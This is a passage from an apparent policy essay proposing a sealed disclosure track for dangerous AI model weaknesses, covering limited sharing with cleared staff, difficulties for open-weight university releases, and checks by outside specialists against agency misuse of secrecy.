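On this track, the usual deadline for telling the developer would still apply. Only a few cleared people at the company would receive the details, perhaps in a secure room. The public would get only a short notice that left out the dangerous details. If the finding rested on classified knowledge, the body could write a shareable version, as the National Nuclear Security Administration did for Anthropic.

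A large company can afford cleared staff and secure rooms, but a university group that publishes a model's weights may have neither. The body might have to warn the companies running the model instead, and would then have to either share the dangerous details more widely or keep the warning too vague to be much use.

The host agency could easily abuse this track, because almost any serious weakness sounds dangerous. If it wanted to keep a router attack secret, it could seal the attack alongside the virus instructions. Specialists outside the agency, such as biologists for a biological risk, should therefore decide whether to seal a finding, and the seal should expire like any other permission for secrecy. If the specialists refused, the finding would return to the ordinary track with its original deadline still running.
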